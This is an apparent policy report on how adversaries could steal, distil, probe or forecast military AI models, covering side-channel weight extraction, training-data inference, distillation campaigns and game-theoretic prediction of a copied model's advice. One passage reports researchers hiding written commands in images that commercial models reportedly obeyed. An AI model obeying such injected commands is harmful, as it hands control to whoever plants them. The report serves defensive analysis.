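If Russia had encrypted its modules, Ukraine might have had to get the weights from a running chip. Chips give off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers they process. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recorded these signals from two Nvidia Jetson boards, one of them from the same Orin family as the modules in the Russian weapons. They worked out individual weights by checking which candidate values best matched the recordings.

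On the older board, the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 9,564 of an image classifier's millions of weights and biases, all from the first two layers. On the newer Orin Nano they recovered 316, all from the first layer. They needed unrestricted physical access to a working device, knowledge of the model's architecture, and identical hardware to practise on. Recording the signals took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and preparing the recordings for analysis took another day or two. The weights on the Jetson Nano were random numbers, so that experiment tested whether the researchers could read weights, not whether they could steal a useful model.

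The analysis took about six minutes per weight on the older board. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take 57 years on one computer, or three weeks on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues concluded that extracting the full model was beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. The newer board is harder to attack because its chip combines four weights in each step in the model's deeper layers, which raises the number of candidates for a step from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The team suggested ways to reduce that number but did not show that they work in practice.

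*BarraCUDA* is still a standard reference for this kind of attack. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists the ability to choose the model's inputs as one of the attack's conditions. That is slightly too strict, because knowing the inputs was enough on the older board. The difference hardly matters with captured equipment, since the captor controls the inputs.

Even a few hundred weights might be useful if the weapon's maker had started from a public model. The captor could compare them with published files, find the closest match, and use it as an approximate copy of the weapon's model. This would work only if the maker's later training had left those weights nearly unchanged.

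A captor that doesn't know the architecture may be able to recover it in a similar way. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models on small devices. They tested 18 vision models, including object detectors, and identified 99.91 per cent of the layers' settings on average. One of their few mistakes was to find 963 units in a layer that had 965. The method takes about three hours per layer, so a network with 80 layers would take about ten days. It doesn't recover weights, and it requires the attacker to run its own models on the same device, which a weapon that accepts only its maker's software would prevent.

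The two attacks worked on different chips, so together they do not show that anyone can recover a complete model from a sealed device. *TPUXtract* lists an earlier attack that read weights from an Intel accelerator through traces left in its memory, but that attack did not identify the layer types. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues have since used the Google chip's signals to recover the inputs that a model is processing. This threatens a device in use more than a captured one, because whoever captures a drone supplies the inputs.

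### Protecting a device that the enemy may capture

Encrypting the stored weights is a first step, and it would have stopped investigators from simply reading the Russian modules. But a drone has to decrypt its model to use it, and without a radio link it also has to carry the key. Secure hardware can keep the key inside a chip that does not release it. The captor would then have to break into the chip, which is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, or measure the chip's signals while it runs the model.

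Encrypting stored weights does not protect them from those measurements, because the chip computes with decrypted weights. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using them. In 2024 RAND described the technology as promising but not ready for production, and its assessment concerned data centres rather than drones.

Horvath and colleagues discuss several ways to make the signals harder to read. A manufacturer can shield the chip, add electrical noise, or have the chip do its multiplications in a different order each time. It can also use masking, which mixes random values into the calculation so that the signals no longer match the weights. Some of these measures slow the model down, which is a serious problem for a drone that has to recognise a moving vehicle before it passes. Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations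 at random points, which would hide where one layer ends and the next begins. Nvidia responded to *BarraCUDA* by advising users to prevent physical access to their devices, but users who launch those devices at an enemy cannot do this.

Anti-tamper design is meant to make physical access useless, for example with a casing that erases the key when someone opens it. The *BarraCUDA* attack assumes that the attacker can open the device and place a probe near the chip, and Kurian's team removed a fan and a heat sink. A reliable mechanism like this would probably have stopped both attacks. It would have to survive launch, vibration and cold without triggering by accident, because a drone that erases its key in flight cannot find its target. It would also need power after a crash.

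Protection can be worthwhile even if it only delays the captor. If extraction takes a month and the owner replaces the model every two weeks, the captor will always have an old version. But an old version probably shares some of the new one's mistakes, as the first section explained.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

A copy of a model can reveal some of its training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Smith and Ingram (2025), describes two methods. In membership inference, the attacker gives the model a particular record and checks how confident its answer is. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct an input that it strongly associates with a label. The paper cites a 2015 experiment that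 reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model.

Faces suit inversion because each label belongs to one person. A label such as "missile launcher" covers many launchers, so inversion would tend to produce a generic one, and the enemy already knows what its launchers look like. If the defender had given a single ship or bunker its own label, inversion could reveal much more.

Membership inference would give the enemy only a rough idea of which of its own hidden sites the defender has photographed. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 such sites and the defender has photographed 50. The enemy runs its own pictures of all 1,000 through the stolen model, using a test that flags 60 per cent of the photographed sites and 10 per cent of the others. The test flags 30 sites correctly and 95 wrongly, so the defender has photographed only 24 per cent of the flagged sites. That is still nearly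 five times the rate among all the sites, and would help the enemy decide which ones to move first. These figures are invented, and a real test would probably be less accurate because the enemy's pictures would differ from the defender's in angle, light and season. Smith and Ingram warn that many attacks in the academic literature ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world.

The enemy could learn other things without any statistical analysis. The architecture shows what kind of input the model takes. If it takes a fourth channel besides red, green and blue, the defender's sensor may record infrared as well. The list of labels shows what the defender is looking for, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Intelligence sources are harder to infer, but if the model strongly recognised the inside of a closed factory, the factory's owners might reasonably suspect that someone had taken a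 camera inside.

Both inference methods work only if the model has retained something specific about individual examples. The more examples a model learns from, the less any one of them usually affects the weights, so the methods should be weaker on models with very large training sets, except for pictures that appear many times. A model trained on half a million hours of drone footage probably reveals little about any one flight. A detector trained on the defender's only 40 photographs of a new launcher is more likely to reveal them, and those may be the photographs the defender most needs to keep secret.

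## Commercial models that both sides can use

An adversary does not need to steal a model that it can rent or download. Many defence systems now start from such a model because a leading language model costs so much to build. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, puts the computing alone at hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract for work that included administration, acquisition and cyber defence, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. Elbaum also reports that the Pentagon has agreements with leading AI companies to run their models on classified networks with no outside connection.

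Pomfret and Pang reported in 2024, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that Chinese researchers, including members of the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from Llama, an American language model whose weights Meta lets people download. The team trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues so that it could process intelligence and help commanders make decisions, but did not say whether it was in service. Meta's terms forbid military use, though the company can do little to enforce them once the files are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since become an army favourite and appears in several of its procurement documents, according to *Reuters*, The Decoder's summary of a 2025 investigation. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so American engineers can study them as easily as Chinese engineers can.

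When the adversary already has the original model, the security measures in the previous section protect only what the military has added to it, which may be small. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, engineers keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them. A model with 13 billion weights, like the one behind ChatBIT, might store some of them in a table of 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The correction to that table can be the product of two smaller tables, 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120, which together hold 163,840 numbers, about 0.6 per cent as many.

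This makes theft easier. Copying the whole model would take about seven hours at the previous section's rate of one megabyte per second, assuming two bytes per weight. Copying only a correction in the same proportion throughout the model would take less than three minutes.

### What the public version gives away

An adversary can learn about the military version of a model from the public version only to the extent that the two behave alike. A defence ministry can make them differ in several ways.

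| What the military adds | Effect on the answers | What the public version still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, placed before every request | They can set priorities, such as which threats to rank first | How the model responds to instructions the adversary guesses, for example from published doctrine |
| Further training | It changes the model's habits by changing its weights | Habits that the training left alone |
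| Classified data, which the system looks up | The answers depend on facts the adversary may not have | How the model weighs conflicting reports, but not what the reports contain |
| Tools, such as a map search or a vehicle detector | The model reads the tool's results and builds on them | Very little about the tool's own mistakes |

The adversary gains most when a weakness from the original training remains uncorrected. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, describes a possible example. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close links to China's military, hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude reportedly read and obeyed the commands. A military system built on one of those models might have the same weakness,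 unless its developers had removed it through further training or filtered the images first. The researchers could not have learned from the public version whether the military system was still vulnerable.

Even a small change in the weights can spoil an attack designed on the public version. Suppose the intrusion detector from the section on queries is a commercial product, with a bias of 0.5 and weights of 2 for outgoing data and −1 for the age of the account. Further training on military traffic raises the first weight from 2 to 3. An intruder controls an account with a rescaled age of 0.95. On the public version, the account can send 0.225 units of data before the label changes to "attack". On the military version the limit is 0.15, so sending 0.225 would set off the alarm. Sending only 0.1 would get past both, but the intruder cannot tell from the public version how far below its limit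 to stay.

There is no public figure for how often attacks on a commercial model also work on the Pentagon's versions of it. Jagielski's team trained clothing classifiers separately on the same data, and the classifiers agreed on 67.1 per cent of images altered to mislead the original. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so after light training it would probably stay closer to its parent than those classifiers were to one another, though it might not after heavy training on unusual data, such as radar images.

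### Distillation copies skills better than mistakes

Companies also use public access to a model to distil it, which means training a rival "student" model on the outputs of the original "teacher". Students originally learned from the teacher's probabilities, but today they mostly learn from text the teacher generates, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Distillation can greatly improve the student. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

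Developers who train a student model on a teacher model's answers want the student to be accurate, so they have reason to remove the teacher's mistakes. Cheung describes a team at Xidian University that worked with a laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The team collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Another team, at Guizhou Minzu University, kept only the GPT-3.5 answers that agreed with one another. Both methods should make the student more accurate but less useful for finding the teacher's errors.

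### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work.

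The U.S. agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state ran or coordinated the campaigns.

The firms allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and unofficial resellers. This probably works because each account's usage can look normal. Lawfare reported that in February Anthropic accused Chinese labs of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. The Hindustan Times article reports that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 180 million messages in five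 months to five Chinese firms, or roughly 1.2 million a day.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have combined two periods. The mistake doesn't disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which American models were used to train which DeepSeek models.

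The agencies recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence with other providers. Altering answers works best in secret, because a distiller that notices can switch to another account. SecureWorld warns that a company could mistake a legitimate heavy user for a distiller. A defence contractor that runs thousands of test questions through a commercial account might then unknowingly assess a model on deliberately weakened answers.

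Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, though it doubts the effect will last. Measures like these look for bulk collection, but someone who wants to know how a model describes 200 photographs of camouflaged trucks needs only 200 requests and would be very hard to tell apart from an ordinary customer.

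### How much distillation explains

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and accused Washington of double standards, noting that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

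AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer questions. Moonshot declined to comment to the French news agency AFP, and AFP could not reach StepFun, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Moonshot had been more forthcoming in July, when the White House accused it of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its own Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to build a frontier model, so the dates are strong evidence against the claim that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that Moonshot used some of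 Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can take days.

Few independent experts doubt that distillation happens. In April, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified to the US Senate on threats to American intellectual property and said there was strong evidence of Chinese companies doing it (Toner, 2026). Cheung cites tests in which output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These results suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot answers that people have posted online.

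How much distillation matters is disputed. According to the June 2026 essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, answers from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning but are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Cheung regards distillation as a serious problem but calls its role "not decisive".

The Hindustan Times article puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. On that rough estimate, distillation saves Chinese labs slightly less than three to six months. They could use it heavily and still make most of their progress in other ways, so Khan's estimate fits Cheung's judgement better than the agencies' "critical core".

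### What Chinese military researchers did with American models

In August 2026 several reports linked distillation to Chinese weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries the full Reuters text. Reuters drew on Cheung's research and added about two dozen military cases.

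The Reuters article describes a 2024 paper from the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until it fitted on a drone. The model could then support navigation and targeting decisions when communications failed. The article also describes researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences who used distillation to run a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters names no American model as the teacher in either case, and the researchers may have distilled their own larger models, as engineers routinely do. Cheung's published study covers neither drone imagery nor target recognition.

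The documented uses of American models are more modest. Researchers in a Chinese military unit wanted software to summarise sensitive source code, but could not send classified code to an outside company. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of other code, trained a domestic model on them, and could then run that model inside military networks. At North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier that could monitor social media. The Xidian team's work with InstructGPT was about reasoning in general. (Several of Cheung's footnotes appear to be out of order, so a reader who wants to find these papers should check the titles against his descriptions.)

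All three American models are old. Cheung puts the usual delay before publication at one to two years, so current work may well go further. A later Reuters review of more than 300 documents, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread into mainstream Chinese industry but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. SiliconANGLE's claim that distillation had given China many models equal to the best American ones therefore goes well beyond the research it summarises.

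Chinese military researchers also worry about attackers who reconstruct a model's abilities from its public answers alone. In January a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on this technique and proposed ways to hide the information that a model's answers contain.

### Does distillation erode the Pentagon's lead?

Elbaum argues that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on frontier models from American companies, so its advantage lasts only as long as those companies stay ahead. By his figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end computing capacity and China has 15 per cent. Distillation lets Chinese firms imitate results that they lack the computing power to discover themselves. An adversary may therefore catch up with a new model before the Pentagon has finished building it into its own systems, even if the Pentagon's version runs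 on a network that no distiller can reach.

The argument is plausible for language models, but one of Elbaum's examples makes imitation look cheaper than it is. He cites Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent $600 to achieve abilities similar to those of Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train. But the researchers started with Llama itself and trained it to imitate an OpenAI model. The $600 covered only the last step in training a model that Meta had already built, so a distiller still needs a good model of its own to start from.

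Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside AI companies and negotiate a period of exclusive access to important new models. He notes that a recent executive order already creates a framework for federal access up to 30 days before public release. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, 30 days would lengthen the American lead by between a sixth and a third. The extra time would help if the armed forces can put a model to use within months, but would help very little if they take two years.

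An adversary can catch up in capability without learning how the Pentagon's own system will behave. The advisory lists 18 American models, from four companies, that Moonshot allegedly distilled. A model trained on the outputs of all 18 is not a faithful copy of any of them. Anyone who wants to know how Claude answers a question can ask Claude, which is cheaper and more reliable than training an imitation. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted its generally available models. Those campaigns would therefore have revealed nothing directly about a military version's instructions, data or tools.

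Distillation can still help someone who wants to attack a model. Cheung describes researchers from two Chinese military universities and an undisclosed army unit who distilled several models into a stand-in and then built tools to attack it. He doesn't report how well the attacks worked on other models.

Elbaum also proposes continually retraining frontier models on fresh data from the theatre of operations. His aim is better performance, but the retraining would also limit what an adversary could learn about the military version from the public one. It would not protect a vehicle detector that the Pentagon had built separately, and it would leave the Pentagon with a small, frequently changing set of corrections that an adversary with the base model would have a strong reason to steal.

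## Predicting what the defender's model will recommend

Without changing a decision-support system's inputs, an adversary can forecast its advice by running a copy of the system on the inputs it expects the original to receive. The adversary can then pick what game theorists call the best response, the action that does best against the predicted recommendation.

The adversary will rarely know the exact inputs, but it can run the copy on many plausible versions of them. Suppose a model recommends which of two sites an air-defence battery should protect, based on the weather, radar tracks and reports of the adversary's aircraft movements. The adversary knows its own movements and can look up the weather, but has to guess what the radars have picked up. If it runs the copy on 1,000 guesses and 900 of them produce "cover site A", it has good reason to attack site B. If the results split evenly,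 the copy is little help.

### One battery and two sites

A hypothetical example shows how valuable a forecast could be. The battery can cover either site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 6. An attack destroys a site unless the battery covers it. The attacker can strike one site and wants to maximise the defender's loss.

If the battery always covers A, the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 6. To do better, the defender has to be unpredictable. If it covers A with probability *p*, its expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) from an attack on A and 6*p* from an attack on B. The attacker will choose the site with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two equal. This happens when *p* is 0.625, which gives an expected loss of 3.75. The defender could even publish this probability, as long as it keeps each night's choice secret.

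*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on computing strategies for games, defines a strategy's exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff. The value is what each side gets when both play as well as possible, here a loss of 3.75 for the defender. The worst case is an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response to it.

| How the defender chooses | Attacker's best response | Expected loss | Exploitability |
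|---|---|---|---|
| Always covers A | Strike B | 6 | 2.25 |
| Tosses a fair coin | Strike A | 5 | 1.25 |
| Covers A with private probability 0.625 | Strike either site | 3.75 | 0 |
| Follows a deterministic model that covers A on 62.5 per cent of nights | Predict each choice and strike the uncovered site | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The last row shows a deterministic model that the attacker has copied. The model always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, so an attacker with an exact copy and the right inputs knows every choice in advance. Someone who only counts how often the battery covers each site could not tell this model from the private draw in the row above. The attacker destroys B on 62.5 per cent of nights and A on the other 37.5 per cent, for an average loss of 6 × 0.625 + 10 × 0.375 = 7.5. The defender would do better to ignore the model and always cover A, because varying a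 choice the attacker can predict only exposes the more valuable site on some nights.

Most forecasts will be imperfect. If the attacker predicts each choice correctly with probability *q*, the expected loss is 7.5*q*, because after a wrong prediction the attacker strikes the covered site. The attacker could inflict 3.75 without any forecast, so the forecast helps only if *q* is above 0.5. At 0.6 the loss is 4.5, and at 0.9 it is 6.75.

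This formula holds only if the attacker predicts both choices equally well. Someone who predicts "A" every night will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, but will always strike B and inflict only 3.75 on average. The general formula is 3.75 × (*q*ₐ + *q*ᵦ), where *q*ₐ is the probability of a correct prediction on nights when the battery covers A, and *q*ᵦ is the same for B. An adversary therefore needs to know how often its copy is right on the less common nights, when the battery covers B, as well as the copy's overall fidelity.

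Real decisions have far more options than this, often too many for anyone to calculate the best response. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) handles games of that size by training a program to learn a best response to a fixed strategy. A stolen model is also a fixed strategy, so the adversary could train a program against it for as long as it liked.

### Taking the final choice away from the model

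The defender can bring the expected loss back down to 3.75 by making a random choice outside the model. The model can still help, for example by estimating how much each site is worth that night. A simple program then sets the probability of covering A to A's share of the total value, 10/16 or 0.625, and a random draw decides which site to cover. Knowing these odds doesn't help an attacker with a perfect copy of the model, who still has to guess the draw.

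The attacker must not be able to reproduce the draw. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the defender stores the seed with the weights, a thief can take both and work out every future choice. Rolling dice would be safer because there is no seed to steal.

Commanders may find randomising hard to accept, because on 37.5 per cent of nights the battery deliberately leaves A, the more valuable site, exposed. If the attacker strikes A on one of those nights, somebody has to explain that the battery was covering B because of a random draw. Drawing at fixed odds also means ignoring useful warnings. If the defender has intercepted an order to attack A, and trusts it, it should cover A. It should randomise only over the uncertainty that remains after it has used its intelligence.

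### Security games at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted this approach because they couldn't guard every road and terminal at once, and an attacker who watched a fixed schedule for long enough could plan around it. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR, the software they built to randomise the schedules. It has chosen the locations of road checkpoints since August 2007 and the terminals for dog patrols since that November.

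ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. If the police have two checkpoints, the software assigns a probability to every pair of roads, based on how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker and how much damage an attack would do. It also allows for several types of attacker with different abilities and aims, since the police don't know which type they face. It draws the schedule at random using these probabilities. The design assumes that the attacker may know all the probabilities, but not the next draw.

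A defender can even benefit from letting an opponent know its strategy. In an example from Pita and colleagues, where the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, the defender gets a payoff of 2 if both sides choose at the same time. If the defender first commits to choosing between its two options with equal probability, the opponent changes its choice and the defender's average payoff rises to 3.5. In the battery example the interests are completely opposed, so publishing the odds neither helps nor hurts the defender.

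Other agencies adopted similar systems. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) adds a system that protects wildlife from poachers in Uganda. Planners in this field assume the worst case, in which the intruder already knows everything about the patrol, which is close to the situation of an army that suspects someone has copied its model.

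Evidence that the schedules prevent attacks is limited. Attacks on airports are too rare to measure the effect, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a review of the research programme that produced ARMOR. The airport police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they started using ARMOR, but the increase may have had other causes. Fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro happens often enough for a better test. *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes an experiment there in which game-theoretic patrol schedules did significantly better than random ones, even though officers had improved the random ones with live information. Fare dodgers are much less capable than a foreign intelligence service, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the method in general than for its use against such an opponent.

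*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) warns that attackers may not always observe the defender's strategy, so the Stackelberg model may not fit. This matters in some games, but here the battery's 0.625 probability limits the expected loss to 3.75 whether or not the attacker has observed it.

### What can spoil the forecast

The figure of 7.5 assumes that the attacker has a perfect copy of the model and knows its inputs exactly, and that the commander always follows its recommendations. Relaxing these assumptions reduces the attacker's gain, but more slowly than one might expect.

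Suppose that, given the same inputs, the copy agrees with the original on 90 per cent of nights. The attacker has to guess some of the inputs, and on 85 per cent of nights its guesses lead the copy to the same answer as the real inputs would. With only two sites, the forecast is correct if both steps go right or if both go wrong and the errors cancel, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. If the errors are equally common for both sites, the expected loss is 5.85, still more than 1.5 times the loss with a private draw.

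The defender may also have updated the model since the theft. At a 2019 special operations conference covered by Breaking Defense in *How To Trick The Enemy*, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University recommended constant updates, which he called "algorithmic agility". But an update protects the battery only on nights when it changes the recommendation. If it changes a fifth of the recommendations and keeps their overall frequencies the same, the expected loss falls from 5.85 to about 5. Changing more of them would protect the battery better, but if the old recommendations were good, many of the new ones would presumably be worse. A private draw avoids this trade-off and works even against a thief who has the latest version.

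Commanders can also overrule the model. If a commander ignores it on one night in five and makes a private draw at the same odds instead, the expected loss falls from 5.85 to 5.43. But commanders usually overrule models for reasons that an attacker may be able to guess. A commander who always moves the battery to A after a near miss there is following a second predictable rule. ARMOR's designers anticipated this problem, so the software warns users if their overrides make the schedule much less effective, for example because they keep choosing a checkpoint that should be used rarely.

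### How consistent language models are as advisers

A language model is harder to predict than the deterministic model in the example because the software usually picks each word by a random draw weighted by the model's scores. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Someone with an exact copy of the model and the exact prompt can therefore find out how likely each answer is, but not which one the defender will receive.

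Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a model's answers vary. They gave five commercial models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked for advice to the American president. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times. Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and reordering sentences produced 0.17, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

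All five models gave answers that differed in meaning. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, with a score of 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for the time being. The second recommended spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defence systems and letting sailors use non-lethal force against Chinese militia vessels. Even at a temperature of 0.2, where chance has much less influence, the answers from OpenAI's models varied more than rewording would explain.

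The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. OpenAI's models still gave advice that differed more than it should have. An adversary would therefore have to guess how a particular staff officer will phrase the question as well as what the situation is.

Those models are now old, and none had military fine-tuning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of eight newer models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied details such as the country the model was advising, and gave every model each resulting prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

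All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models were more consistent on other subjects. All five answers agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

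These results still leave a lot of room for prediction. On another 24 per cent of escalation prompts, four of the five answers agreed, and on most of the rest three did. By a rough calculation, just under 80 per cent of all answers matched the most common answer to their prompt. An adversary with an exact copy could run the expected prompt many times, predict the most common answer, and be right nearly that often, provided it had the prompt right. The prompt matters a great deal, since the share of nuclear answers, averaged across the models, was 10 per cent when the acting state was the United States and 31 per cent when it was North Korea.

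The defender wants consistent advice, because a staff officer can't do much with a system that recommends restraint one hour and a nuclear threat the next. But the more consistent the advice, the more accurately an adversary can predict it from a copy of the model. Of the eight models, Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation, so a copy of it would have been the most useful for forecasting.

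### Why inconsistent advice is poor protection

Inconsistent answers would protect the defender as well as a private random draw only if they came in the right proportions. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) describes a case in which they did not. Language models played rock-paper-scissors against a simple program that could see the probability of each possible next move, but not the move itself. An adversary with a copy of the defender's model would have roughly the same information. The program assumed that the model would make its most likely move and played whatever beat it.

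A player who chooses at random loses a third of the rounds, whatever the opponent knows. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, trained to follow instructions, lost 67 per cent and won 17 per cent. Before that training, the same model lost 49 per cent. In a game of hide and seek, a hider who chooses at random escapes about 85 per cent of the time, but the instruction-trained model escaped only 31 per cent. So the training that makes a language model useful as an adviser also seems to make it easier to predict. The program always knew the model's exact input, so these games favoured it more than a war would favour an adversary.

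Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models on a game that closely resembles the battery example. Two players each choose one of two options. The first player wins larger prizes when the choices match, and the second when they differ. In one version, the first player gets $80 for a match on the first option, $20 for a match on the second, and $10 otherwise. The $80 prize makes the first option tempting, but an opponent who expects that choice can avoid a match by choosing the second. In equilibrium, the first player chooses each option half the time.

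When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the tempting option in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, as did 96 per cent of the people in an earlier experiment. An opponent who knew this could limit them to little more than $10 a round, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium. If the battery favoured A as strongly, covering it on 97 per cent of nights, an attacker who struck B would inflict an average loss of 5.82.

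Some of the models' choices only looked random. In a version where both matches paid the same, the models chose each option about half the time overall, as they should have. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the options, and the models nearly always picked whichever came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. As with the battery's deterministic model, the frequencies are right, but anyone who knows the input can predict the choice.

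Foster then removed the strategy from the task and told the models to choose one option with a stated probability. None did this reliably without help, but they came much closer to the stated probabilities when they could request random numbers from a tool. In the game, however, most remained exploitable even with the tool, because they still had to decide what odds to use and whether to use the tool. A defender who wants the protection of a random draw should therefore have ordinary software calculate the odds and make the draw, without letting the language model change the result.

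### Forecasting without a copy

An adversary without a copy of the model can try to predict its advice from its past behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame experiment in which researchers found no predictable pattern in how five language models escalated. Later work has been more successful. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), researchers fitted a statistical model of choice to the crisis decisions of eight language models, using at least 1,613 observations for each combination of model and role. They have not yet checked the statistical model's predictions against a separate benchmark. An adversary could collect that many decisions from a commercial model in a simulation, but would never see a real government face that many crises.

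Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Before each move, each model forecast its opponent's next step on a scale from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Depending on the model, 51 to 66 per cent of forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move. This is a generous standard, because economic sanctions (20) and a ground advance (70) are 50 points apart.

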